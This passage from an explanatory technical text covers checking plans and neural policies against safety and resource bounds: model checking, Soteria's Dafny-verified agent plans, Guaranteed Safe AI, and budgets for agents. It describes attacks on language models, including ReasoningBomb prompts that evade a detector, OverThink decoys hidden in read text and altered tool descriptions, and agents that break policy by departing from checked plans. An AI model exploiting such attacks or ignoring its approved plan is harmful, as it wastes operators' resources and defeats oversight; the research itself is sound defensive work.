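| Depot to school | 18 | 21.6 | 78.4 |
| School to clinic | 25 | 30.0 | 48.4 |
| Clinic to depot | 30 | 36.0 | 12.4 |

The plan passes with 12.4 Wh left. If the robot may retry the last leg once, for example after turning back at a blocked path, it uses another 36 Wh in the worst case. That would take the battery to −23.6 Wh, so the plan fails. It would fail even without the margin, because the estimates alone would add up to 103 Wh. The operator could forbid the retry, or add a stop at the clinic to charge the battery by 33.6 Wh, which would leave exactly 10 Wh after a retry. Retries need a limit, as loops do, because no battery would be large enough for the worst case of a plan that repeats the leg until it succeeds.

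### Why checking is easier than planning

Replaying a plan of 30 actions takes 30 rounds of checks and updates. Finding such a plan can take far longer. If the robot has 20 possible actions at each step, there are about 10<sup>39</sup> sequences of 30 actions. Good planners avoid trying most of them, but no known method is fast on every problem. When problems include numeric quantities, no procedure can decide for every problem whether a plan exists.

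Jiang and colleagues gave their planner, Fast Downward, up to 30 minutes and 30 gigabytes of memory per problem. In their hardest group of problems, the median plan had about 87 actions, which a validator can replay almost instantly, so the plan serves as its own certificate. Some puzzles are exceptions because even their shortest solutions are extremely long, but nobody would ask a robot to carry out a plan that long.

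### Plans with branches

A simple replay follows one execution, but a plan with a branch has several. Model checking covers all of them. The checker takes a finite set of states, the possible steps between them, and a rule. It either confirms that every execution obeys the rule or returns one that breaks it.

The rule is often a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

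- G p means that p holds now and in every later state.
- F p means that p holds now or in some later state.
- X p means that p holds in the next state.
- p U q means that q holds now or later, and p holds in every state until then.

Take this plan for a parcel of medicine:

1. Drive to the clinic and ring the bell.
2. If someone answers, check their ID, release the parcel and drive home.
3. If nobody answers, release the parcel in the porch and drive home.

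The operator's rule is that the robot must not release a parcel before checking an ID, written as ¬released U checked, where ¬ means "not". The model checker follows both branches and returns a counterexample in which the robot rings, nobody answers, and it releases the parcel.

Suppose the planner changes step 3 so that the robot takes the parcel home. The checker rejects this plan too, because p U q requires q to happen eventually, and on this branch the robot never checks an ID. The new plan is fine and the formula is wrong. It should also permit executions in which the robot never releases the parcel:

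(¬released U checked) ∨ G ¬released

Both branches now pass. This mistake is easy to make when writing such formulas. Here it only caused a good plan to be rejected, but a mistake in the other direction would let a bad plan through.

The same method covers loops and resources. If step 3 were "ring again", the rule F home would fail, and the counterexample would be a run in which the robot rings forever. A limit of three rings would fix this. If the state includes the battery level, the rule G (battery ≥ 10) fails on the branch where the robot retries its last leg.

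The main difficulty is the number of states, which can double with each added yes-or-no fact. Bounded model checking reduces the work by using a solver to search only for executions that break the rule within k steps. Finding none proves the rule only if no execution of the plan can go beyond k steps.

### Uncertain durations

Drive times vary in practice, and checking only the slowest case can miss a failure. Suppose a nurse can accept the parcel between 10:00 and 10:10, the robot can't wait outside, and the drive takes between 12 and 20 minutes. If the robot leaves at 9:45, it arrives at 10:05 on the slowest drive but at 9:57 on the fastest, before the nurse can accept the parcel. Only a departure between 9:48 and 9:50 works for every possible drive time. If the drive could take up to 25 minutes, no departure time would work.

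If the robot may wait outside, any departure up to 9:45 works even for the longer range. But the plan now depends on when the robot arrives, which it observes during the trip, and the battery check has to include the longest wait. Planning researchers call a plan dynamically controllable if the robot can choose each start time from what has happened so far and still meet every time limit. Paul Morris and Nicola Muscettola published an efficient test for this in 2005. The test needs a shortest and longest time for each action, so it doesn't work for an action like "wait until the lift is free" unless someone can say how long that might take.

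### Translating a language model's plan

Language models usually write plans in ordinary language, which must be translated before a validator or model checker can read it. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) used language models for this translation in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*. GPT-4o and GPT-5 turned each plan from the benchmark PlanBench into a state model and its goal into an LTL formula. The researchers then used the model checker NuSMV to test whether the plan was valid. For comparison, they also asked the language models directly whether each plan was valid.

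| Model | F1, with model checking | Plans without a verdict | F1, when simply asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.5% | 34.6% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5 | 96.3% | 6.9% | 99.7% |

F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, so a score of 100% means there were neither. Ramani and colleagues scored only the plans that received a verdict. Model checking made both language models less accurate, almost certainly because of translation errors rather than errors in NuSMV. The GPT-5 version was wrong about once in every 180 plans it passed. Ramani and colleagues also found that some of the formal models GPT-5 wrote passed without fully reflecting the original plan.

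The goal formula, F goal, is also weaker than a PDDL validator's test. It is true even if the plan reaches the goal halfway through and then undoes it, whereas a validator checks that the goal holds in the final state.

Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, use LTL only as a hint. A language model translates a household task into a formula, and a language model then reads the plan a few actions at a time and moves, adds or removes steps. In one example, the formula for making tea is

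F heat_water ∧ F add_tea ∧ F serve

This requires all three things to happen but doesn't specify their order, so a robot that served the tea before heating the water would satisfy it. Removing the LTL step reduced the similarity of the corrected plans to reference plans only from 0.183 to 0.178, on a scale where 1 means identical. Removing the language model's review reduced it to 0.072. Grigorev and colleagues call this verification, but the judge is a language model that can be wrong (its best F1 score was 0.65), so the method may improve plans but can't establish a bound.

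### Letting a planner find the plan

A language model can also describe the problem in PDDL and leave a conventional planner to find the plan. Jiang and colleagues trained several models to do this. If the planner rejected a description, the model received the error and could revise the description up to five times. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, training alone raised the share of readable descriptions for which the planner found a plan from 9.7% to 80.1%. Adding the planner's feedback raised it only to 80.7%. On problems with 30 to 40 objects, the success rate of the complete method was about 42%.

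These results probably overstate how well the method would work with real requests, because a program generated the English descriptions from the PDDL files using fixed templates, and a person would leave out facts that seem obvious.

A solvable description may also describe the wrong problem. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a delivery problem in which the model omitted a road between two places. The planner found no plan, and the model correctly added the missing road. But a model could also make a problem solvable by adding a road that doesn't exist, and the resulting plan would be valid for the description but might not work in the real town. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared the resulting plans with plans for the original problems, and report that 81.2% agreed for Llama. By their own definitions, this figure couldn't exceed about 69%, so it is unclear what it measures.

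The survey by Dantas and colleagues reports a more direct test of translation. On the Planetarium benchmark, 96.1% of GPT-4o's PDDL problems were correctly formed, but only 24.8% described the same problem as the English text. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. A tool that checks only whether the PDDL is correctly formed would therefore have accepted most of GPT-4o's wrong translations. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably do better.

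### How long a plan can be checked

None of the 38 studies in Dantas and colleagues' survey applies model checking to tasks of realistic length, such as repairing a large program, which can take hundreds of actions. The systems in the survey that verify plans handle 5 to 30 actions. Studies the survey missed may have verified longer plans, since a repeat of the search in September 2026 found ten earlier papers that all three reviewers thought should have been included.

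Simpler checks can handle much larger plans. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, which checks an agent's workflow graph, which consists of the steps its developers laid out in advance and the connections between them. It checked graphs with up to 5,000 steps in under a second. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule requiring a person to approve certain steps. AgentProof can't check an agent that chooses each step as it goes, because such an agent has no workflow graph.

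### Soteria

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, avoid translating finished plans by having the language model write in a small planning language from the start. A plan in this language consists of states, tool calls and conditions that determine which call comes next. Dafny, the verifier from the earlier section on proofs, then checks three things before the agent calls any tool:

- Every call meets the tool's preconditions.
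- No state is impossible to reach, and every state has a possible next step unless the plan ends there.
- Every path obeys the customer's policy.

One example is an airline agent that cancels bookings. The policy permits this only within 24 hours of booking and only if the passenger hasn't flown yet. The model's first plan looks up the booking and cancels it if it is less than 24 hours old. Dafny rejects the plan because one path reaches the cancellation without checking whether the passenger has flown. The model receives the error and can revise the plan up to eight times.

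Plans for longer tasks are easier to verify if the model assembles them from smaller plans that Dafny has already checked. Each smaller plan has a contract, and the proof of the larger plan relies only on these contracts. With GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed when the model could use smaller verified plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write everything itself.

He et al. tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models and found no policy violations. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6 as percentages of tasks.

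| Tasks | Completed, no safeguards | Completed without a violation, no safeguards | Completed without a violation, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings (50) | 64.0 | 52.0 | 88.0 |
| Retail orders (114) | 53.5 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
| Files and documents (43) | 30.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

On the airline and retail tasks, Soteria made the agent more compliant and more successful, but it raised the cost of each airline task from about 32 cents to 80. The agent completed fewer of the file tasks than before, but more of them without a violation.

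Plan checking alone did not prevent all the violations. In a separate test on the airline tasks, an agent using GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations without plan checking and 10 when its plans were checked with Dafny. With Gemini 3 Flash, the count fell from 27 to 24. The agent treats the plan as guidance and may make a different call, and some plans never passed all the checks. The violations stopped only when Soteria also blocked forbidden calls during execution. Soteria has a stricter mode that permits only the steps in the plan. A bound proved for a plan would need similar enforcement, because the bound may not hold if the agent departs from the plan.

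The 100% figure measures compliance with the rules as He and colleagues encoded them. A language model drafted the rules from the written policies, and people then checked them, which took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks. He and colleagues still found wrongly encoded and missing rules when they audited the results. They corrected these errors, but a company that deployed the system would not have known about them beforehand.

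Soteria also doesn't limit the time, energy or number of calls a plan may use. Its progress test ensures that there is always a next step, so a plan that loops endlessly can pass. The other systems in this section that check language models' plans don't test them against a time or energy budget either, although planning tools have handled such budgets for more than twenty years.

### When the model of the world is wrong

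Even if the translation is perfect, the actions may not behave as described. The delivery robot keeps its reserve as long as its three legs use at most 90 Wh in total, about 23% above the estimates. Snow, a worn battery or a heavy parcel could push the total above 90 Wh. The validator's result would still be correct, because it only established that the plan works if each leg needs no more than the stated amount.

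The facts in a model can also be hard to measure. A plan may have the robot release the parcel once the door is open, but something has to judge whether it is. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on AI-written programs for robots, reports how unreliable such judgments can be. In one benchmark, thirteen systems judged from images whether a robot had succeeded at a task. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. In an analysis of another system's failed attempts, about a quarter involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it.

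### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from delivery rounds to powerful AI systems in general. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
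- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

PDDL planning has the same structure on a small scale, with the action descriptions as the world model and the battery reserve as the specification. The guarantee can also be probabilistic, such as a chance of blackout below one in a million per year.

The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme based on this idea and initially led by Dalrymple. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. One part of the programme would develop languages and tools for writing models and checking proofs, another would use advanced AI to build the models, and a third would apply the results. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford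 researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), the programme had £59 million in funding and nine teams were working on applications. One Oxford team wanted to coordinate millions of car chargers, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid, where operators had not used learned controllers because these lacked safety guarantees.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme moved effort away from machine learning in late 2025 and expanded its work on languages and tools, then later turned its applications work towards cybersecurity. ARIA says the mission is still to build a mathematical toolkit for assuring AI, and names cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first uses. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, which took new proposals until 31 October 2026 and plans further rounds every quarter.

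ARIA says it made the shift so that the rest of the programme would fit the larger ambition for the tools. The new applications are also much easier to model than a power grid. A program or chip design is already a formal object, so a proof can apply to it directly, although a chip still has to be manufactured correctly and software still runs on physical hardware.

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

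Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs can't give strong guarantees about what AI systems do in the physical world. A proof is about symbols, and he thinks nobody has a model good enough to connect those symbols to reality for the threats that worry people most. For example, proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects in a human body, and no existing model comes close to doing that. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about the starting conditions, such as the state of that particular body. Dickson also doubts that AI will solve the problem in time, because an AI system able to build such models might already be dangerous.

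One reply from supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI is that the model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. It can give a range wide enough to include what happens, just as a timing analysis assumes a cache miss whenever it can't rule one out. The delivery robot's operator doesn't need to know how much energy a leg will take, only that it won't take more than 36 Wh. This works well when people can measure the relevant quantity and the range stays narrow. For a DNA sequence, the range would have to include both "harmless" and "deadly", so a checker that rejects anything possibly deadly would reject every sequence.

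Another reply is to narrow the task. An AI system that may only propose charging schedules for batteries can affect the world in fewer ways than one that can send emails and hire people, so its world model can leave out much more. Engineers already do this when they certify an aircraft for stated weather conditions and weights. But the guarantee doesn't cover anything outside those limits, and somebody has to make sure the system stays within them.

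Dickson's objection is strong against guarantees for AI systems that may do almost anything, and fairly weak against an energy limit for a robot on known roads. Even for the robot, though, a limit of "at most 36 Wh" depends on measurements of batteries, motors and weather. A proof can't replace those measurements, but it can show exactly which ones the limit depends on.

Dalrymple has become doubtful that the science needed to make advanced AI systems reliable will arrive in time. In January 2026, according to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he told The Guardian that this was unlikely given the economic pressure, and that the next best thing was to control the systems and limit the damage they could do.

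## What if the planner or part of the program is itself a neural network?

A validator can replay a written plan before execution, but a neural network used as a policy provides no written plan to replay. For most networks, it is easy to determine how much time and memory one decision takes, but determining what a long series of decisions can lead to is hard even for small ones.

### The cost of one decision

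A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed series of layers. Each neuron multiplies every number from the previous layer by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In many networks it then replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. Suppose a robot's controller takes 10 sensor readings, has one layer of 64 neurons, and gives a score to each of 4 actions. The first layer needs 10 × 64 = 640 multiplications and the second needs 64 × 4 = 256, a total of 896 per input. If each multiplication takes at most 20 clock cycles, including its addition and memory reads, together they take at most 17,920 cycles, or 112 microseconds on a chip running at 160 million cycles per second. An ordinary analyser can derive this bound because every loop runs a fixed number of times.

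Some networks do more work on some inputs than on others. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) surveys inputs designed to exploit this. An object detector, for example, proposes many boxes that might contain an object, then compares them in pairs to remove duplicates. Ten boxes need at most 45 comparisons, but 1,000 boxes can need 499,500. An attacker can produce hundreds of false boxes by putting a pattern in front of the camera. To bound the work, a developer has to limit how many boxes enter the comparison. Gu and colleagues point out that one widely used detector has a setting that limits only how many boxes are kept afterward, which doesn't reduce the number of comparisons.

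Other networks stop early when their confidence score for an answer is high enough. An analyst can bound their resource use by assuming that every layer runs. An attack that prevents early stopping can't push resource use above this bound, but it removes the intended saving.

### Language models and their memory

A language model runs its whole network once for each token it writes, so its cost depends on the length of its output, and only a cap limits that length. Memory grows too. For every token in the prompt and the output, a standard model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. This cache takes

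2·L·H·d·b·n bytes

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value pairs stored per token in each layer, d the length of each list, b the number of bytes per number, and n the number of tokens so far. A model with L = 32, H = 8, d = 128 and b = 2 needs 131,072 bytes per token. At 32,768 tokens, the cache takes about 4.3 gigabytes. Some newer designs compress the cache or discard old tokens, and need less.

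The model also compares each new token with everything in the cache, so later tokens take longer. If the prompt and output together are limited to a fixed number of tokens, the total time is at most that number multiplied by the time for the slowest token. But the time for the slowest token is hard to bound on a shared server, because it depends on other users' requests. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that filled a server's shared cache and made requests wait 20 to 280 times as long for their first token.

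### Inputs that lengthen computation

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some prompts make them write far more than others. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short, natural-looking prompts that trigger long reasoning. Running the target model on every candidate prompt would have been slow, so they used a small network to predict the reasoning length in about 0.2 milliseconds. On ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the prompts produced 18,759 tokens on average, six to seven times as many as ordinary questions. A detector that examined both prompts and outputs missed 98.4% of the attacks.

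A cap on response length limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues with responses capped at about 32,000 tokens, hostile prompts made up 10% of the traffic but used 64.3% of the computing time, and throughput for everyone else roughly halved.

An attacker can increase a model's resource use without writing the prompt. *OverThink* (2025) describes an attack that hides decoy problems in text that the model reads while answering someone else's question. The answers stayed the same, but the model used up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens on one set of questions, and coding agents used up to 12.7 times as many. Gu and colleagues describe another attack, which changes the written descriptions of an agent's tools to lead it into long chains of tool calls. The agent still completed its task, but at up to 658 times the normal cost.

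These multiples depend partly on the cap, because an attack that always reaches the cap gives a multiple ten times larger if the cap is ten times higher. None of the attacks breaks a bound calculated from the cap, since that bound already assumes the longest permitted output. Telling a model to be brief, or training it to reason briefly, lowers the average output length but doesn't guarantee a maximum.

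Capping each call doesn't bound the whole task either. An agent limited to 32,000 tokens per call can use 6.4 million if it makes 200 calls, so the number of calls also needs a limit.

### Generated programs that call a model

The same problem affects an ordinary program with a model inside it. This one sorts messages to a hospital ward:

```python
def triage(messages):           # at most 200 messages
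    for m in messages:
        if ask_model(m) == "urgent":
            page_nurse(m)
```

The loop makes at most 200 passes, but the program's text doesn't show how long `ask_model` takes. The analyser needs a contract for each call, as it does for unanalysed library code. If `ask_model` takes at most 3 seconds and `page_nurse` at most 1, the loop spends at most 800 seconds in these calls. That bound fails if the model's provider is busy and takes 10 seconds per answer.

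Behaviour properties have the same gap. The checker has to allow for either answer to every message, so it can prove that the program pages a nurse at most 200 times, but not that every urgent message leads to a page.

A loop that waits for the model's approval has no bound even with a time contract:

```python
while ask_model("Is this good? " + draft) != "yes":
    draft = ask_model("Improve this: " + draft)
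```

A contract that covers a single call can't limit how many times the model returns "no". A counter would fix this, and a limit on the length of each answer would stop `draft` from growing without end. A call to an unknown tool, such as another company's booking service, needs the same kind of contract. If the program runs code that the model returns, the checker has to examine each new piece of code before it runs.

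### Following every reachable state

To bound the behaviour of a whole run, an analyst needs the network and a model of its environment. The analyst starts with all permitted starting states, works out every state that one decision could lead to, and repeats this for the next decision. If none of these states breaks the rule, the rule holds for the number of steps checked.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes checking a policy's behaviour over many decisions from checking one decision at a time. A one-decision check might test whether a robot with an obstacle straight ahead could ever choose "forward", given the noise in its sensors. Tools for such checks are the most mature and need no model of the environment, but they can miss small errors that are harmless in one decision and add up to a collision later.

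The simplest way to cover all inputs at once is to track ranges, as the eBPF verifier does for registers. Take a tiny network with inputs a and b, each between 0 and 1:

- h₁ = max(0, a − b)
- h₂ = max(0, b − a)
- y = h₁ + h₂

Both a − b and b − a lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This upper bound is sound but twice as high as necessary. Whenever h₁ is above zero, h₂ is zero, so y never exceeds 1. Interval propagation doesn't find the tighter bound because it bounds each neuron separately, without tracking that both depend on the same inputs.

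The loss of precision grows with each step. Suppose a robot starts within 1 metre of the centre of its lane, and at each step its policy moves it back by half its distance from the centre. The true range of positions halves at each step. An interval analysis treats the position and the correction as unrelated, so it adds a correction of up to 0.5 metres to a distance of up to 1 metre and gets a bound of 1.5 metres. After two steps the bound is 2.25 metres, so the analysis can't confirm that the robot stays in a lane that extends 2 metres either side of the centre. After ten steps the bound is about 58 metres, although the robot is within a millimetre of the centre.

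### Trading precision for time

An analyst can tighten the ranges by splitting them. If the analyst cuts the ranges of a and b in half and treats the four combinations separately, each gives y ≤ 1, which is exact. But for a drone with 12 state variables, cutting each range in half produces 4,096 combinations, and cutting every half again produces about 16.8 million.

Another way is to keep formulas instead of plain ranges. When z is between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. So h₁ ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (b − a + 1)/2, and their sum is at most 1 because a and b cancel. The leading tools use linear bounds like these. In the lane example, they would account for the correction cancelling half of the position. In larger networks, the gap between each neuron and its line leaves some error, which still builds up over many steps.

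A solver can avoid the error by treating each neuron as two cases, one where its total is negative and one where it isn't. This gives an exact answer, with a counterexample if the rule fails. But the problem is NP-hard. With 64 such neurons there are 2<sup>64</sup> combinations of cases, though solvers skip most of them.

In tests by Marzari and colleagues on a network for avoiding aircraft collisions, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. An approximate method found 90.8% of them in 12.8 seconds, and one based on sampling found 90.5% in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Developers can use the faster methods to find faults, but not to prove a bound, because both miss more than 9% of the unsafe inputs.

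### How many steps can be verified?

Training a policy to be easy to verify helps a great deal. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) trained their controllers until a tool could verify one step, then two, and so on, while returning to starting states from which the controllers had nearly failed. For some tasks they trained up to four controllers, each for different starting states.

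*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) studies planners that generate a whole path from an image or an instruction. Such planners often have millions of neurons, but verification tools can handle only a few hundred. For one planner with about 750 neurons, the computed range of possible paths grew without limit even though the actual paths stayed close together.

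So Nath and colleagues had the planner produce a path, which then stayed fixed, and used a second network with two layers of 8 neurons to steer the robot along it. The tool had to analyse only this small network and the robot's motion. The table compares the number of steps verified.

| System | Wu and colleagues | Best other method in Wu and colleagues' test | Nath and colleagues, following a fixed path |
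|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping to its lane | 80 | 8 | – |
| Car among moving obstacles | 50 | 13 | – |
| Wheeled robot | – | – | 100 |
| Drone moving in two dimensions | 50 | 14 | 100 |
| Drone moving in three dimensions | 15 | 4 | 100 |

The last column isn't directly comparable, because a fixed path makes the problem easier and the drones had one obstacle to avoid instead of five. The runs are also short. In Nath and colleagues' test, each of the drone's steps lasts 0.05 seconds, so 100 steps are five seconds of flight. The analysis took 36 minutes in three dimensions. Wu and colleagues proved safety for at most 80 steps, though they found no failures when they sampled ten million starting states and ran each for 500 steps. Their proofs apply to a neural network's approximation of how the vehicle moves, not to the vehicle itself.

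Simulation alone can miss rare failures. In one of Nath and colleagues' tests, a million simulated flights produced only seven collisions. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls the search for such failures falsification, and notes that finding none does not guarantee that none exist.

If the environment has few enough states, an analyst doesn't need to look inside the network. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, query the policy in each reachable state and give the results to a model checker. This works for a network of any size, but only if the policy has no memory and the states are discrete. The largest test took 22 minutes and had 40,960 states, fewer than the 65,536 possible when a state consists of 16 yes-or-no facts.

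That test, a climbing game, also shows why the analysis should cover every possible action. Gross and Spieker got a collision probability of 0 when they analysed only the policy's most likely action in each state, and 1 when they included every action the policy might choose.

Agents built on language models are much further from being verifiable. They remember earlier steps, generate text by random sampling, and act on websites and files that nobody has modelled. Marzari and colleagues list memory and the transformer design of language models among the open problems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that useful models of the environment are hard to produce. Researchers do compare verification tools for small neural controllers in a yearly competition, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025).

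### Replacing the network with something simpler

A developer can train a large network and then fit a decision tree or a short program that imitates it. Wu and colleagues cite a 2018 method by Osbert Bastani and colleagues that extracts decision trees from trained policies to make verification easier. For the robot in its lane, a tree might contain three rules:

- If x is above 0.2, move 0.3 metres left.
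- If x is below −0.2, move 0.3 metres right.
- Otherwise, go straight.

Each decision takes at most two comparisons. If x is between 0.2 and 1, the next position is between −0.1 and 0.7. If x is between −1 and −0.2, the next position is between −0.7 and 0.1. A robot that starts within 1 metre of the centre is therefore within 0.7 metres after one step, and a bump of up to 0.3 metres still leaves it within 1 metre. This makes being within 1 metre of the centre an invariant, so the proof covers any number of steps, not just 80 or 100.

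The proof applies to the tree, so the robot has to run the tree instead of the network. The robot may perform worse if the tree imitates the network badly. Trees also work much better with a handful of measurements than with camera images, because the brightness of one pixel reveals almost nothing about whether the road is clear. If a tree needs millions of branches to imitate a network, it may be no easier to verify than the network.

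Nath and colleagues instead replace each path the planner proposes with the most similar one from a stored set of verified paths. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner, only 16% of 50 runs were safe when the robot followed the proposed paths directly, while every stored path was verified as safe for the same starting positions. But the robot can follow only paths prepared in advance, and if the obstacles move, a tool has to check the stored paths again, which took about 0.12 seconds in one test.

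### A verified fallback

The network can also keep control as long as a simpler controller could still prevent an accident. Suppose a robot drives at up to 1.5 metres per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared or more, and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. Braking from top speed takes at most 1.5² / 2 = 1.125 metres, and the robot covers at most 0.15 metres between decisions. A guard lets the network act only if the nearest obstacle is at least 1.275 metres away, the sum of these distances, and otherwise applies the brakes. After any step the guard permits, the robot still has at least 1.125 metres in which to stop.

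Safety requires verifying only the guard and the brakes, not the network. The network's computing time no longer affects safety either, because the guard can brake if the network produces no output within 0.1 seconds. The proof assumes that obstacles stand still, the sensor measures distance correctly and the floor isn't slippery. It doesn't show that the robot will ever complete a delivery.

The guard itself has to be verified. Nath and colleagues tested a neural-network safety filter trained to override the controller whenever an action looked unsafe, and only 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe. They explain that such filters usually learn the safety conditions from sampled states, so the conditions may fail in states between the samples. Marzari and colleagues similarly argue that learned safety certificates move the verification problem from the policy to the certificate. Guards that are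 guaranteed to block unsafe actions have so far worked mainly in small environments with discrete states.

A fallback also needs a safe action that is always available. A delivery robot can stop almost anywhere, but a drone has to land, and an agent that stops halfway through a bank transfer may leave the money in neither account. When stopping isn't safe, the fallback is a plan with several steps, and someone has to check that plan too.

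## What do limits enforced at run time add?

A timer can stop any program after two seconds, including code that no analyser can handle, and it needs no ranking function, invariant or processor model. But it guarantees only that the program stops, possibly with its work half done. A time bound proved beforehand guarantees that the program reaches its end in time, though only for code the analysis covers and only if the proof's assumptions hold.

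| | Proved bound | Run-time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Code it works for | Code the analyser can handle | Any code |
| Guarantee | The program finishes within the bound | The program stops at the limit, finished or not |
| Cost | Analysis before the first run | A small delay in every run, and lost work if the limit stops the program |
| Assumptions | Inputs, hardware and called code behave as stated | The timer or counter works, and stopping does no harm |

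A run-time limit is useful even when a program has a proved bound, because it can reveal a false assumption in the proof. Suppose the proved bound is 1.5 seconds and the operator sets a timer to 2 seconds. If the timer goes off, one of the proof's assumptions was false, such as a cycle count in the timing table. Plans need enforcement too, since Soteria's agents stopped breaking the rules only when Soteria also blocked forbidden calls during execution.

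### Timeouts, memory caps and counters

A timeout can measure processor time or clock time. A program that waits forever for a reply uses almost no processor time, so only a clock timeout will stop it. But a clock timeout may stop a good program if other work keeps the processor busy. If a program reaches its memory cap, the operating system refuses further requests for memory or ends the program.

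A counter, like the one in the capped Collatz loop, stops a program after a fixed number of steps. On the same input, it stops the program at the same step on every machine, however busy the machine is. The Ethereum blockchain relies on this because thousands of computers run the same programs, called smart contracts, and have to agree on the results.

Ethereum measures computation in gas. Each instruction uses a set amount, and the user who submits a transaction sets a limit and pays for the gas. If the transaction runs out of gas, every computer running it stops at the same instruction and undoes its changes, but the user still pays. A transfer between two accounts can't be left half finished, because both accounts are in the same ledger.

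Users lose money when a transaction runs out of gas, so it helps to know the worst case beforehand. *Running on Fumes* (Albert, Gordillo and colleagues, 2018) describes GASTAP, a tool that derives upper bounds on gas from a contract's code. If the gas limit is above the bound, the function can't run out of gas. Where an instruction has two possible charges, GASTAP assumes the higher one. At the time, for example, writing to storage used 20,000 gas if the old value was zero and the new one was not, and 5,000 otherwise. GASTAP found bounds for 91.85% of the 258,541 public functions in more than 29,000 real contracts.

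Some of these bounds grow with the data a contract stores. One of Albert and colleagues' examples is a lottery that finds the winner by going through a list of players. Suppose checking each player uses 3,000 gas and the rest of the function uses 50,000. With a limit of 16,777,216 gas, the function can check at most 5,575 players. If the winner is further down the list, the lottery can't pay out.

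The user can't raise the limit above 16,777,216 gas, the most Ethereum has allowed for one transaction since its Fusaka upgrade (Ethereum Foundation, *Fusaka Mainnet Announcement*, 2025). *EIP-7825* (Rebuffo and Wahrstätter, 2024) proposed the cap because a single transaction could otherwise use all the gas available in a block. The *EIP-7825 Empirical Report* (Ethereum Improvement Proposals, 2025) counts 96,564 transactions that the cap would have affected, out of about 252 million over six months, and 19% of the affected transactions had set a needlessly high limit.

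### Agents that overspend

Agents that call language models are harder to meter because the price of a call depends on how much the model writes. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites a report of two agents that exchanged clarification requests for eleven days, in a system that ran up a $47,000 bill.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents of overspending from public reports about 21 agent projects. The largest cost about $2,150. Khan added feature requests and gaps that developers had acknowledged, then sorted the resulting 110 entries by cause. Retry loops account for 27 entries, poor visibility of costs for 22, growing prompts for 13, the lack of a proper budget mechanism for 12, and delegation from one agent to several helpers for 11. The other 25 involve storage, ignored settings, and images or other media. Two raters agreed only moderately on the causes, so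 these counts are rough. Khan selected projects partly because they had such problems, so the catalogue doesn't show how common overspending is.

Delegated work can exceed a shared budget even if every helper checks the budget first. In one of Khan's experiments, three helpers shared a budget of 60 units, and each made a call that used 23. Each helper checked the budget before its call and recorded its usage afterwards. All three checked before any had recorded its usage, so all three calls went ahead and used 69 units in total. This happened in all 30 trials.

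A lock fixes the problem by making each helper reserve its spending before the next one checks the budget. Khan's helpers reserved 31 units per call to be safe, so only one call fit, and none of the 30 trials overspent.

Programmers forget locks, so Khan wrote a budget type in Rust that makes the mistake a compilation error. A program can't copy a budget, and using one consumes it. Spending 31 units from a budget of 100 returns a new budget of 69, and splitting a budget produces parts that add up to the original. The compiler rejects any program that tries to spend the old budget again.

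Keeping total spending within the limit still depends on checking, before each call, that the remaining budget covers the call's estimated maximum, because the type doesn't prove that the limit holds. In Khan's tests, a correctly locked Python counter worked just as well. The check can also prevent work from starting. When Khan split 60 units between three helpers, each got 20, less than the 31 it had to reserve, so none could start. With 100 units, all three finished and spent 69.

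Khan's default estimate reserves four to six times the real cost on average. It can still be too low for some reasoning models, because their providers bill for hidden reasoning that the limit on output length doesn't cover. For those models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's controls.

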